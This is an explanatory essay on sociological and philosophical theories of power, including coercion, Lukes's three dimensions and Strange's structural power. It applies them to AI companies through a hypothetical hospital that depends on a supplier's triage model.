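# Structural power versus direct coercion in theories of power applied to AI

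## What separates coercion from structural power and domination?

Theories of power in sociology, political science and philosophy try to explain how one person, organisation or state comes to control what others do. Direct coercion makes people comply by hurting them or threatening to, as a robber, a police force or an army might. Structural power is control over the arrangements within which other people choose, such as the rules of a market or the technical standards of a network. A party that holds it may never threaten anyone. Scholars disagree about how far structural power reaches, whether it can last without force behind it, and whether it wrongs the people who live under it.

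The disagreement bears on artificial intelligence because a few companies and states control the most advanced systems. An AI leader is a company or state that controls the most capable AI systems or the inputs used to build them. A model is a program trained on large amounts of data to write, classify, answer questions or carry out tasks, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Training and running one takes compute, which means chips and the data centres that house them. Customers usually do not receive a copy of a frontier model but use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the supplier's machines and receive answers. The supplier can therefore alter the model, raise the price or close the connection remotely.

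A hospital group might run its patient records, triage (sorting patients by urgency) and billing on one company's model through an API. Its administrators may go months without thinking about that company. How much power does the company have over them, and what kind?

### Power over, power to and power with

Most later writers start from the German sociologist Max Weber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) quotes his definition of power as the probability that someone in a social relationship will be able to carry out his own will "despite resistance". The translation in Who Rules America's *Studying Power* has "chance" instead of "probability" and allows the holder to be a number of people. In both versions, Weber describes a position that someone can occupy without using it.

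In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl wanted to define power in a way that political scientists could measure. In his definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would say he had power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he directs them to turn left or right at a crossing where they would normally go straight.

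Dahl expresses that comparison as a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B does x if A performs some act w, and p₂ the probability that B does x if A does not. The amount of A's power, for that act and that response, is M = p₁ − p₂. Suppose that Jones, one of Dahl's students, has about a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, his chances don't change, so M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him, his chances rise to about 99%, so M is about 0.98.

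The measure does not depend on what A intends, so a supplier could have power over a hospital by accident. M can also be large for an act that A never performs. On these numbers, the teacher already had power over Jones before saying anything. This fits the sense of "power over" used in the rest of the argument, which is one party's capacity to secure another's compliance, whether or not anyone uses it. The political theorist Steven Lukes reached much the same view in 2005, when he wrote that power "is a potentiality, not an actuality".

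Dahl was doubtful about broad comparisons of power. In his example, he can get ten students to take a Friday afternoon examination they would rather skip, and the New Haven police can stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. Dahl thought any answer to which of them has more power would be arbitrary, because no valid scale combines the number of people, the kind of response and the change in probability. The same caution applies to saying that an AI company is now more powerful than a government without specifying over whom and in what respect.

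"Power to" is the ability to get something done. John Wentworth's *Three Notions of "Power"* gives the example of Benjamin Jesty, an English farmer who in 1774 protected his wife and children from smallpox by infecting them with the milder cowpox. Louis XV of France commanded a kingdom but died of smallpox the same year. "Power with" is the ability people have when they act together, and the philosopher Hannah Arendt reserved the word "power" for this alone. A single purchase can increase more than one kind of power. The AI model may give the hospital's doctors more power to treat patients while giving the supplier more power over the hospital, so showing that a technology has benefits does not establish who controls whom.

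### Force and threats

Force is physical action that removes a person's choice, such as arrest, seizure or killing. Coercion secures compliance by threatening to leave someone worse off. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats both as types of coercion, the first physical and the second volitional. Someone whom guards drag into a cell need not do anything, whereas a robber's victim has to act by handing over the money. J. R. Lucas, writing in 1966, took imprisonment to be the paradigm of coercion, while Robert Nozick's 1969 article, the source of most modern discussion, dealt only with threats. Separating force from coercion is more useful for the case of AI, because a state has police and soldiers, while a software company's power is mostly the ability to leave people worse off if they refuse.

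Nozick set out conditions under which P coerces Q into not doing something. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P wants to stop Q from doing A and tells Q that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes A less attractive than not doing it. Q finds this credible and does not do A, at least partly to avoid the consequence. So if the supplier tells the hospital group that it will lose triage if it signs with a rival, and the group believes this and stays for that reason, the supplier has coerced it, even if the supplier was bluffing. The conditions also cover coercing someone into acting.

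The stakes have to be high enough. David Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, writes the requirement as an inequality. Let T be the threatened consequence. Then the utility to Q of complying and escaping T, minus the utility of refusing and suffering T, must reach some threshold n:

u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n

A now stands for what P demands. "Your money or your life" meets any sensible threshold, but "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" does not. Zimmerman admits that he cannot say exactly where the threshold n lies, and gives the example of a man who must pay $199 or have ink thrown on his $200 blazer. For a hospital, losing triage overnight is closer to losing one's life than to having one's shoelaces tied together.

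### Worse off than what?

An offer, unlike a threat, proposes to make someone better off, but the two have the same logical form. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, from a pharmaceutical company with a life-saving drug to sell. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, the situation with which one compares the outcome of refusing.

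Nozick distinguished threats from offers using two baselines, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. These are usually the same. For example, people normally aren't killed for keeping their wallets, and they ought not to be. The baselines differ in his example of an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat another human being. In such conflicts, Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would plainly prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

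Nozick's other example is closer to software. A drug supplier who has always sold an addict his dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. Morally he ought to supply nothing, but the addict prefers the normal course of events, in which he gets the drug for $20, so Nozick counts the new demand as a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers* varies the case so that the police arrest the regular dealer and a new one will supply the drug if the addict beats somebody up. Judged by what normally happens, this is an offer, however vile. A demand can therefore be a threat when it comes from an established supplier but an offer when it comes from a new one.

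Now suppose the AI company tells the hospital group that it will cut off service unless the group accepts new terms, which let the company train its next model on patient records. If the baseline is what the administrators expected, another year like the last, this is a threat. If the baseline is what the company owes the group, the answer depends on the contract. While the contract runs, cutting off service is also a threat. Once the contract has expired, and if the company has no further duty to the group, the company is only declining to give it something.

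Nozick's test may be too generous to the customer. Harry Frankfurt objected that it turns every price rise into a threat. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) explains his alternative, which is to subtract the proposer's intervention and see how the recipient would have fared without it. On his account, a refusal to supply becomes a threat only when the supplier has the buyer in its power, meaning that the buyer cannot readily get the thing elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious loss, and faces an unfair price. This seems right about bread, but it is harder to apply to the hospital because one has to decide how much to subtract. If we subtract only the new demand, the service continues, so the demand is a threat. If we subtract the supplier's whole history with the group, the administrators would have bought another system or kept their records clerks. Because they let the clerks go, a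 hospital that loses the service now may be worse off than if it had never signed. In that case the cut-off is a threat even on this second baseline, which had seemed more favorable to the company.

Zimmerman resists building fairness or rights into the definition of coercion. He cites a donor who threatens to end his yearly gifts to a college unless it admits more women. The threat is coercive even though the donor owes the college nothing and may be asking for something just. Zimmerman also argues that if one must establish who has a right to what before calling a bargain coercive, the moral dispute is already settled and the charge of coercion adds nothing. For him the buyer's alternatives matter more. A seller who raises his price when the customer can do better elsewhere has only made an unattractive proposal. Even an offer can coerce, on his view, if the person making it has actively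 kept the other from something better. Kiener illustrates this with an employer who offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking for another. A supplier that stores records in a format no rival can read, and then offers a renewal, is in a similar position.

No baseline is generally accepted, and some theorists doubt that one concept of coercion fits every purpose. It makes sense to state the baseline whenever one alleges coercion. For the hospital, the most natural baseline during the contract is the service on the agreed terms. After the contract ends, much depends on the exit cost, which is what a dependent party loses by leaving for its best alternative.

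### Punishment, payment and belief

*The Anatomy of Power* (1983), by the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, distinguishes three ways of getting people to submit. Condign power makes the alternative painful enough, compensatory power offers a reward, and conditioned power works through persuasion and belief. Force and coercion are both forms of condign power. A discount for signing a ten-year contract is an example of compensatory power, and a profession's settled belief that an AI model gives the best answers is an example of conditioned power. Galbraith thought history had broadly moved away from condign power and towards the other two.

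This classification is a good starting point, but it sorts the ways in which people come to submit and has no obvious place for whoever set their choices. Structural power, as the political economist Susan Strange defined it, is the power to shape the frameworks within which others must choose. Domination is the condition of being subject to another's uncontrolled power, even if the other never uses it. Power is uncontrolled, or arbitrary, when nothing forces its holder to answer to the people it affects. Some writers use "domination" more broadly, for any unjust power over others.

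### Five situations at one hospital

In the first hypothetical case, armed officers raid the hospital group's offices, remove the administrators and seize the servers. This is force, because it works whether or not the administrators agree. An AI leader that is a state could order the raid, while a company would ordinarily have to persuade a state to act on its behalf.

In the threat to cut service, an executive calls the chief administrator and says that triage will be shut off on Friday unless the group drops its plan to move billing to a competitor. The contract has two years left. This is coercion by any of the baselines above, even though the police have not acted.

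When the supplier changes its terms, it tells all its customers that from June every record must follow a new format it designed and every bill must go through its payment system. It has not singled out the hospital and may hardly know it exists. The administrators could leave, but that would take two years, so they accept. This is structural power because the supplier has changed the conditions under which a whole sector works.

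"Accept or leave" is sometimes a threat. Nozick distinguished threats from warnings, and the handout *Coercion* (2026) works through his case of an employer who announces that the factory will close if the workers elect a union. The employer is warning them if he would prefer to close a unionized factory and says so only to inform them, but he is threatening them if he commits himself to closing in order to penalize a vote for the union. It remains disputed which he is doing if he really would prefer to close but announces it to deter them. Similarly, a supplier may retire its old format because maintaining two is expensive, or because it wants to punish customers who keep a rival's software, and the administrators could see the same notice in either case. So structural power and coercion can overlap, and a supplier with structural power will often find coercion easy.

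In the case of the unquestioned default, the supplier ships the triage model with a setting that moves patients down the queue if they seem likely to miss appointments, and there is no notice about it. New nurses learn the ranking as the way triage works. The supplier has no resistance to overcome, in Weber's sense, yet some patients wait longer than they would under a rule that the hospital had debated. Lukes is the main theorist of such cases, in which power keeps a question from coming up or shapes what people want. But if the hospital would have chosen the same setting after a full discussion, the supplier is like Dahl on his street corner, commanding drivers to keep to the right when they would do so anyway.

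The last supplier holds its prices steady and makes no demands. But its contract allows it to end the service at thirty days' notice for any reason, no regulator or court would review the decision, and the hospital still needs two years to leave. Under the definition above, the supplier already dominates the hospital, though philosophers dispute whether unused power of this kind is a wrong in itself. A neighbouring hospital might have the same software at the same price, and staff might notice no difference in their daily work, but its contract obliges the supplier to justify any cut-off before a judge and to keep the system running until a replacement is ready.

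## How does Lukes find power where nobody is threatened?

An observer comparing the supplier's power over these two hospitals might begin by recording their disputes with it, and would find none. Both pay their bills and follow the triage ranking, and nobody complains. Researchers using the leading American method for studying power in the 1960s would have found no power at either hospital. Steven Lukes thought the method was at fault. *Power* (Lukes, 2005) reprints the short 1974 essay in which he argued for viewing power in three dimensions, and adds two chapters that defend and correct it. Each dimension covers cases that the previous one misses and requires evidence that is harder to obtain.

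### Counting wins and losses

The method came out of a dispute over who ran the United States and its cities. In the 1950s the sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter claimed that small elites did. Dahl replied in 1958 that neither man had tested his claim. He said a proper test needs a well-defined group and a fair sample of important decisions on which that group wants something different from everyone else. The claim passes only if the group regularly gets its way on those decisions.

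Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961). He chose three areas (urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations) and worked out for each decision who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed someone else's and whose proposals had failed. He counted the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. These were different people in different areas, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. He also thought that voters had considerable indirect influence, because politicians kept the next election in mind.

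Lukes calls this the one-dimensional view. Its merit is that other researchers can check the tally, but the tally covers only proposals that somebody made. Dahl concluded that any dissatisfied group could get a hearing in New Haven, yet he had studied groups that did get one. Politicians may also drop a proposal because they fear how voters or the largest employer in town would react, which leaves no vote to count.

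### Keeping an issue off the agenda

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this objection in *The Two Faces of Power* (1962). They argued that people can exercise power by winning votes, but also by making sure that only harmless questions come to a vote. They borrowed the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase "organization is the mobilization of bias". The values, rituals and procedures of any organisation make some conflicts easy to raise and others difficult. If a hospital's only software committee is a purchasing committee, it will discuss prices, and a nurse who worries about which patients wait longest will have no committee to raise it with.

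In a 1970 book, Bachrach and Baratz defined a nondecision as a decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. A nondecision can suppress a demand before anyone voices it, keep it out of public view, stop it before it reaches the people in charge, or wreck it later when officials carry it out. Their example was Baltimore, where the mayor and business leaders deflected black residents' demands with appointments, task forces and some welfare measures. The residents eventually got into city politics through open struggle, including riots.

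A researcher working in this second dimension looks for grievances, including those people voice only outside official channels. At the hospital, the researcher would look for nurses who complain in the break room about the triage default. Bachrach and Baratz hold that if nobody complains, the researcher must presume the consensus is genuine. They admit that observation cannot settle whether it is, and suggest leaving the problem to philosophers.

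### Shaping what people want

Lukes thinks people's interests can suffer even when they have no grievances, because people learn what is worth complaining about. They may accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, think it natural, or believe that God ordained it. A party that can produce this acceptance through schooling, the press or control of information never has to win an argument. Lukes calls this the third dimension of power.

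Lukes also objects that Bachrach and Baratz trace every exclusion to somebody's decision. An institution's habits can keep a question from coming up for decades without anyone choosing that result.

Lukes uses the term "latent conflict" for cases where nobody objects but the interests of the powerful conflict with the real interests of those they exclude. Real interests are roughly what people would choose if they were relatively autonomous and, in particular, free of the power in question. Anyone who claims that the supplier has shaped the nurses' wishes therefore needs evidence that the nurses would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and evidence of how the supplier prevented this.

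The first is hard to supply because it depends on p₂ in Dahl's subtraction, the chance that B would do the thing anyway. In an open quarrel, B says what B would rather do, which gives a fair idea of p₂. When B is silent, estimating p₂ requires other evidence.

### Clean air in two steel towns

In *The un-politics of air pollution*, Crenson (1971) asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. Neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could fully explain it. He then compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

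U.S. Steel had built Gary, which owed its prosperity to the company and had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party when it passed its air pollution ordinance. According to Lukes, who treats the study as a model, people in Gary long avoided the issue of air pollution because of how they expected U.S. Steel to react, so the company hardly had to do anything. One activist remembered its executives agreeing that air pollution was terrible and then doing nothing either way, and he thought a fight might at least have achieved something. When the issue did emerge, largely because the federal government or the state might step in, U.S. Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it.

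A comparison of two cities is weak evidence, especially when they differ in both industry and party politics, so Crenson compared interviews with political leaders from 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was also less likely to become one where industry kept quiet about it. Strong parties generally held the issue back too, since clean air goes to everyone and gives a party few specific favours to hand out. But where industry had a high reputation for power, a strong party made pollution more likely to become an issue, which Crenson attributed to the party using it to gain influence with industry.

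Lukes raises a technical difficulty that he leaves mostly unsolved. Suppose that U.S. Steel's reputation and the party organisation were each enough to keep clean air off Gary's agenda. Removing either one would have changed nothing, so Dahl's measure of power, M, is zero for both, although together they kept the town silent for years. Lukes distinguishes an "effective" exercise of power, which changes the result, from an "operative" one, which would have been enough on its own. Dahl's measure captures only effective power, so an actor with a low score isn't necessarily weak.

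Crenson has good evidence about agendas. He shows that a company benefited for years from other people's expectations, without making threats and almost without acting. But he has little evidence about beliefs, and Lukes himself places the study on the border between the second and third dimensions of power. Activists in Gary knew that the air was bad and wanted a law, and nothing suggests that residents had come to like the smoke.

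The study also depends on what the residents would have chosen. Lukes says that people would obviously rather not be poisoned, but he also assumes that clean air did not have to mean unemployment. That is a large assumption in a town with one main employer. A steelworker who kept quiet to protect his job, though nobody had threatened to take it, may have made a sensible bargain or may have misjudged what the company would do.

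### An Appalachian valley

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) deals more directly with beliefs. Gaventa studied the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, where a British-owned company had bought most of the land in the late nineteenth century. Mining families there stayed poor although the land held valuable coal, and he wanted to know why they so seldom protested. He argued that people who had lost open fights over land and unions came to expect defeat and stopped making demands. In his account, many eventually stopped believing that anyone could change their situation.

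Gaventa's history plausibly explains how the dimensions of power can reinforce one another, but it is less successful at isolating the third. A miner whose employer also controls his house might keep quiet because he is convinced, resigned or frightened, and he would look much the same from outside. The valley's residents had also suffered real defeats, some of them violent, so their silence is weak evidence that a company could silence people without any earlier use of force.

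### Who says what people would have wanted?

The political scientist Nelson Polsby attacked this whole line of research in 1963. He argued that if analysts may decide what a class of people "really" wants, they can accuse any members who disagree of false consciousness, the Marxist term for mistaken beliefs that lead people to support an order that harms them. No behaviour could then count against the theory. Polsby added that for every event, countless others did not happen, and outsiders can always pick the ones that suit their politics.

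Suppose a theory predicts that poor people, left to themselves, would demand higher taxes on the rich, but they don't. Raymond Wolfinger argued that either someone's power has stopped them or the theory is wrong, and their silence fits both explanations equally well.

Lukes answers that power may have been exercised even if this is hard to prove, which is true but doesn't show that it was. His better answer is that indirect evidence exists. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci suggested watching what people do in abnormal times, when the usual authorities lose control, and Lukes gives the Czechs in 1968 as an example. One can also watch how people use opportunities in normal times. The sociologist M. N. Srinivas found that lower castes in India frequently adopted Brahmin customs in order to rise, although this was forbidden in theory. This suggests that there was less agreement on the caste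 system's extreme hierarchy than there appears to be.

Lukes recognizes that rising within the caste system isn't the same as rejecting it. He puts more weight on the Untouchables, who at various times converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, religions that proclaimed equality and offered a way out of caste.

Tests like these partly answer Polsby's objection, because their results can count against the person who suspects hidden power. A hospital could switch off the triage default in a few wards, explain to the nurses what the default had been doing, and see whether they ask for it back. If they do, the charge that the supplier manipulated them looks weaker, but it isn't refuted, since people often keep a preference long after whoever taught it to them has gone. If the nurses turn against the default, a sceptic could say that the explanation swayed them. Lukes concedes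 that such evidence will never be conclusive.

Polsby's worry about the analyst's politics is harder to remove. Lukes leaves it to B, choosing independently of A's power, to identify B's real interests. This is meant to stop tyrants from claiming to know best, but someone still has to judge whether B's choice is independent enough. In the 2005 chapters he rejects the old Marxist habit of inferring people's interests from their class. He looks favourably on the "capabilities" approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which asks whether people can do the things that any decent human life requires. He also admits that several conflicting standards are defensible. A third-dimensional claim therefore always contains a value judgement, which the person making the claim should state.

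People can also become content without being manipulated. In Aesop's fable, the fox cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, who emphasized this mechanism, doubted that the powerful could produce willing submission at all. Lukes replies with John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian women, who were taught to regard their subjection as natural. The example is persuasive because one can point to the teaching. Without such a mechanism, contentment is not evidence of power.

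### Pretending to agree

James Scott's *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) treats most of the silence that Polsby was inclined to take for consent as acting. Scott distinguishes a public transcript, which is what subordinates say and do in front of the powerful, from a hidden one, which is what they say among themselves in slave quarters, villages and taverns. Historians mostly have records of the public transcript, in which the serf bows and praises his lord. Where Scott can find traces of the hidden one in songs, jokes, rumours and folktales, he finds steady criticism and a good deal of quiet cheating.

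Scott describes a thick version of false consciousness, in which subordinates come to believe in the values that justify their position, and a thin version, in which they come to think that position is inevitable. He thinks neither holds for slavery, serfdom or untouchability. Slaves and peasants rose up fairly often and nearly always lost, so if they misread their situation, they seem to have been too hopeful about it. This is a good argument against the thin version, at least for the people who rebelled.

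But most of Scott's cases involve whips, forced labour or prison walls, and Lukes is right that this limits what they can show. Scott himself suggests that people under heavy coercion are less likely to agree sincerely, since the threat is reason enough to obey. Lukes is not sure of this. If it is true, sincere acceptance should be more common where coercion is mild, which is where Lukes most needs to find it. A nurse who follows the triage ranking is under no such threat and has little reason to feign agreement, so her acceptance is probably real.

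Lukes also objects that Scott treats compliance as tactical even where no hidden transcript survives, which assumes what Scott has to show. A person may pretend to accept some things and sincerely believe others. Scott partly concedes this when he says that Gaventa's study of the miners supports both versions of false consciousness.

Charles Tilly, another sociologist, listed reasons why people might comply with arrangements that seem to hurt them. They may be resisting in secret, getting something in return, or pursuing esteem or identity through the system. They may be unaware of their true interests. Force and inertia may hold them in place, or they may lack the means to resist. Tilly also allows that all of these may apply at once. Only the explanation about true interests requires Lukes's third dimension of power, so a researcher who finds a quiet workforce has to rule out the others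 before concluding that this kind of power explains the quiet.

### A capacity, used or unused

In 1974 Lukes defined the exercise of power over people as affecting them in ways that go against their interests. He later called this a mistake. Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), insists on separating the capacity from its use. Lukes now does the same, drawing on the philosopher Anthony Kenny. He warns against equating power with its exercise, as Dahl's followers did when they counted victories, or with resources, as people do when they count weapons. The United States had far more weapons than its enemies in Vietnam, yet it lost. Measuring an AI company's power only by the size of its data centres also confuses power with resources.

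The correction widens the theory. If a party gets what it wants because of how others regard it, without having to act, Lukes thinks its power is "all the greater". A party can also be powerful while serving other people's interests, as a good teacher is. He now reserves "domination" for power that works against the interests of those subject to it, whereas the definition given earlier depends on whether anyone controls the power. He also drops the assumption that each side has a single set of interests, since the nurse who finds the triage model convenient at work may have different interests as a patient next year.

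In the silent hospital, the claim that a supplier *could* shape what nurses think does not require proof that it already has. But most evidence for a capacity comes from seeing someone use it, there or in a similar place, so the claim still needs some proof, though less.

Morriss and Lukes still disagree about blame. Morriss holds that one may condemn a society for leaving people powerless without finding anyone who made them so. Lukes agrees that it would be paranoid to see a culprit behind every misfortune. Many people cannot afford decent housing in large cities because of the uncoordinated choices of buyers, lenders, developers and planners, which he calls a structural problem. But if politicians could fix it and do not, he counts their inaction as a sign of their power.

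### Agents, algorithms and occasional coercion

In a 2025 preface written for a new edition and published in the magazine Circus Bazaar, Lukes now describes social power as the capacity to secure the compliance of others, whether or not they gain by it. This is close to the sense of "power over" used here.

Lukes attributes power to agents, who may be individuals or collective bodies such as companies, and never to impersonal structures or "machines or algorithms", because we want to know whom to hold responsible. On this view, the triage model has no power over patients, but its supplier and the hospital's managers may.

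Lukes observes in the preface that the design of people's choices can steer them without any particular agent having meant to manipulate them, and a default setting can easily work like that. His 1974 essay helps to settle whether this counts as exercising power. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its scientists are unaware of the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By the same test, a supplier exercises power over patients if it could check which of them its default pushes down the queue, even if it did not intend that effect.

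Lukes says little about artificial intelligence. He declines to predict how it will change power, because he thinks nobody can make confident claims while the changes are still under way, and observes only that it empowers people with the expertise to use it over people without. He also discusses whether AI models could be agents, and sides with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues, who compare them to print, libraries and markets as ways of organizing human knowledge. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) leaves more room for autonomous systems that take part in governing and may come into conflict with their makers' goals. If such systems arrive, Lukes will need to say who is responsible for them. The case against an AI company can already be made, since everyone accepts that the company is an agent.

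The preface also stresses that the dimensions affect each other. When censors punish a few writers, others start to censor themselves, and after a while some of them sincerely accept the limits. The influence can also run in the other direction, when shared symbols and rituals sustain a resistance that later becomes open. Bachrach and Baratz described agenda control as keeping issues out, but Lukes adds a new example in which the second Trump administration produced so many issues at once that opponents could not concentrate on any of them.

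Lukes agrees with republican philosophers, who define freedom as independence from anyone's uncontrolled power, that domination can exist even while that power goes unused. But he adds that domination may secure compliance only if someone uses coercion "from time to time", with force in reserve in case coercion fails. He mentions Voltaire's joke about punishing one man to encourage the others.

Lukes says only that a reminder "may" be necessary, and he gives no evidence for how often. The case of Gary, Indiana, suggests that the interval can be long, since Crenson thought U.S. Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue of air pollution down without any action by the company. Lukes wrote in 2005 that inactive power is often left over from earlier coercion, though not always, and that people sometimes defer out of misplaced fear. So a supplier that has never cut anyone off might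 still find its customers deferential, perhaps because they have seen another company do it or have read the contract terms that allow it.

### Instrumental, structural and discursive power

Researchers who study large companies often use Lukes's dimensions under other names. Doris Fuchs (2013) turned them into instrumental, structural and discursive power, and Srivastava and Bullock apply her scheme to AI. Instrumental power is direct and visible influence, such as lobbying or campaign donations. Structural power comes from an advantageous position, such as when a company's market share lets it set the agenda or makes it "too big to fail". Discursive power shapes preferences, identities and reputations, such as when a company teaches customers to expect fast delivery everywhere.

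All three can operate at once. Srivastava and Bullock imagine Apple launching a virtual-reality headset. The company lobbies to avoid scrutiny over privacy, connects the headset to the phones and watches that people already own, and encourages them to want one. Srivastava and Bullock mainly use the scheme to sort what governments and companies can do with AI in matters of violence, markets and rights. They count a state's use of AI to watch its population as structural power, along with big technology companies' hold on data, computing power and skilled staff. Propaganda that a government tailors to each reader counts as discursive power. These examples illustrate what AI might add to someone's power, and Srivastava and Bullock do not try to measure whether tailored propaganda changes minds.

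The new labels are convenient but imprecise. A company can hold most of a market and still fail to keep an awkward question off the agenda. Srivastava and Bullock also count American export controls on advanced chips as structural power. Yet a ban is an open act by one government against a rival, and Dahl's account of power already covers it without Bachrach and Baratz's addition. *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) departs further from Lukes. It roughly follows his three levels but puts threats to humanity's existence at the third, where he had put beliefs and desires.

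The word "structural" needs the most care because Fuchs and Strange use it differently. Fuchs uses it for a strong position within a market or a political system. Strange's sense is much broader and concerns the frameworks themselves. A company that sells half of all hospital software has structural power in Fuchs's sense. To have it in Strange's sense, the company would also have to decide things that its competitors and their customers must accept, such as the format in which every hospital keeps its records.

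## How does Strange's structural power work?

Susan Strange thought that scholars of international relations asked too often which state could coerce another, and too rarely who had arranged the situation in which both had to act. Structural power is the power to arrange that situation. A company that decided the format of every hospital's records would have this kind of power. Strange set out her theory most fully in *States and Markets* (1988), whose chapter on power later appeared in Spanish as *El poder en la economía mundial* (Strange, 2025).

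Strange defined relational power much as Dahl had defined power, as getting others to do what they would not otherwise do. In 1940, for example, Germany got neutral Sweden to let German troops cross its territory. Strange defined structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done", in a passage that Maria Gwynn quotes in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*. Whoever holds it shapes the frameworks within which states deal with each other, with people and with companies. In Strange's example, grain traders protected themselves with futures contracts, which fix a price now for delivery later, because American markets worked that way. Even the Soviet Union accepted this when it bought grain, though no American official had to demand it.

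Strange thought structural power went further than setting agendas and writing international rules. She gives the example of a man who can knock a woman down. In a society run by men, she argues, his power over her also comes from his higher standing, better legal rights and control of the family's money, so he doesn't even need to threaten her. This is a good example, but because the man can still knock her down, it doesn't show that the rights and the money would be enough by themselves.

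In Strange's simplest example, parents promise to buy their son a bicycle if he studies hard, and he remains free to go out and play. This is an ordinary offer, and Dahl's subtraction would show its effect. But the promise would be worthless if the parents didn't control the family budget, and that control is the source of their structural power. Structural power of this kind explains why one party's offers and threats count for more than the other's.

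### Security, production, finance and knowledge

In a 1975 article, *What is Economic Power, and Who Has it?*, Strange described three dimensions of power: security, ideology and the economy. By the late 1980s she was describing four structures. Haggart and Germain (2025) note in *Strangely inspired* that she never defined "structure". They reconstruct her meaning as a set of institutional arrangements that marks off an area of activity and governs how people normally make decisions in it.

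In the security structure, power lies with whoever can protect people from violence or expose them to it. Frightened people will give up a great deal for protection, which may include letting the protector control matters such as food or the courts. They also accept a greater risk that the protector will become a danger to them. During both world wars, British and American patrols stopped neutral merchant ships. A captain without a certificate showing that the British or American authorities had approved his voyage and cargo could lose both ship and goods. Strange says the whole arrangement was based on the warships' power over the merchant ships. Force created the structure, but the allies needed to use it less once merchants adjusted to the rules, because they did not have to seize every cargo bound for the enemy.

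The production structure concerns who decides what people make, by what methods and on what terms. In the 1950s and 1960s the large oil companies knew how to find and sell oil, while the governments of oil-rich states could offer only permission to do so. Any government could refuse the royalties the companies offered, but they were so much larger than any other income it could hope for that refusing was hardly a practical choice. The companies' hold weakened once governments had learned the oil business and saved enough of the royalties to bargain from a strong position.

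Until then, Strange writes, most governments found the consequences of expelling the companies unacceptable, as Iran's experience in 1951 had shown. Western companies boycotted Iranian oil, and in 1953 Britain and the United States also helped overthrow the prime minister who had nationalised it. Iran is therefore a poor case for separating structural power from force, but the royalties probably explain why most other governments never confronted the companies.

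For Strange, finance means control of credit. In an advanced economy, banks can create credit, provided that people trust the banks to do so and the banks trust the borrower to repay. Credit lets the borrower buy things without first working or trading for the money. Strange complained that many Marxists still thought investors had to accumulate profits year after year before they could build anything. A lender changes what a company can do by granting a loan, refusing it or raising its price. If a manufacturer cannot borrow the money for a factory, the factory goes unbuilt even though nobody ordered the manufacturer not to build it.

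Power in the knowledge structure belongs to people who have knowledge that others want and can withhold it, or who control the channels through which it travels. Priests once held such power over kings, and guarded it by keeping ordinary believers ignorant. In Strange's own time, the most sought-after knowledge was advanced technology. A government that cannot develop a technology has to choose among the versions and conditions that its suppliers offer. Strange also included beliefs in this structure, so it overlaps with Lukes's third dimension of power. She thought the knowledge structure was the hardest of the four to describe, partly because much of it is beyond any state's control.

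In all four structures, the holder of power can change the range of options open to other people without seeming to press them towards any one. This may mean adding options as well as removing them. Oil royalties gave governments money they would not otherwise have had, but also made them dependent. A hospital that gains a good triage model is in a similar position.

### A pyramid that stands on its point

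Strange pictured the four structures as the faces of a transparent triangular pyramid, each touching the other three and helping to hold them in place. She imagined the pyramid balancing on one of its points, because resting it on a face would suggest that one structure permanently supports the rest. She was disagreeing with Robert Cox, another founder of international political economy, whose model she compared to a layer cake with production at the bottom, the state in the middle and the world order on top.

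Strange also disagreed with the realists, who hold that military force always decides in the end. She conceded that this is undeniably true in the last resort, but argued that most relationships never reach that point and that force plays only a part in many decisions. This is a large concession, and it leaves open how much the expectation of a last resort affects decisions made well before it.

Strange's main illustration is the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe after the Second World War. In 1948 the United States alone had atomic bombs, and its conventional forces in Europe were second only to the Soviet Union's, but military strength could not restart European industry. That required food and machinery, which American producers could supply, and credits in dollars, which everyone would accept. Many Europeans also believed the Americans meant to build a better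 world for others as well as themselves, and this belief strengthened American authority. Strange thought the United States could not have exercised such power over the recipients without its productive and financial strength.

Weakness in one structure can also undo strength in another. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, French forces were probably superior to his in men and aircraft. Strange argues that France and Britain did not act because they disagreed about whether the 1919 peace settlement was wise, and this division over ideas lost them their power over European security.

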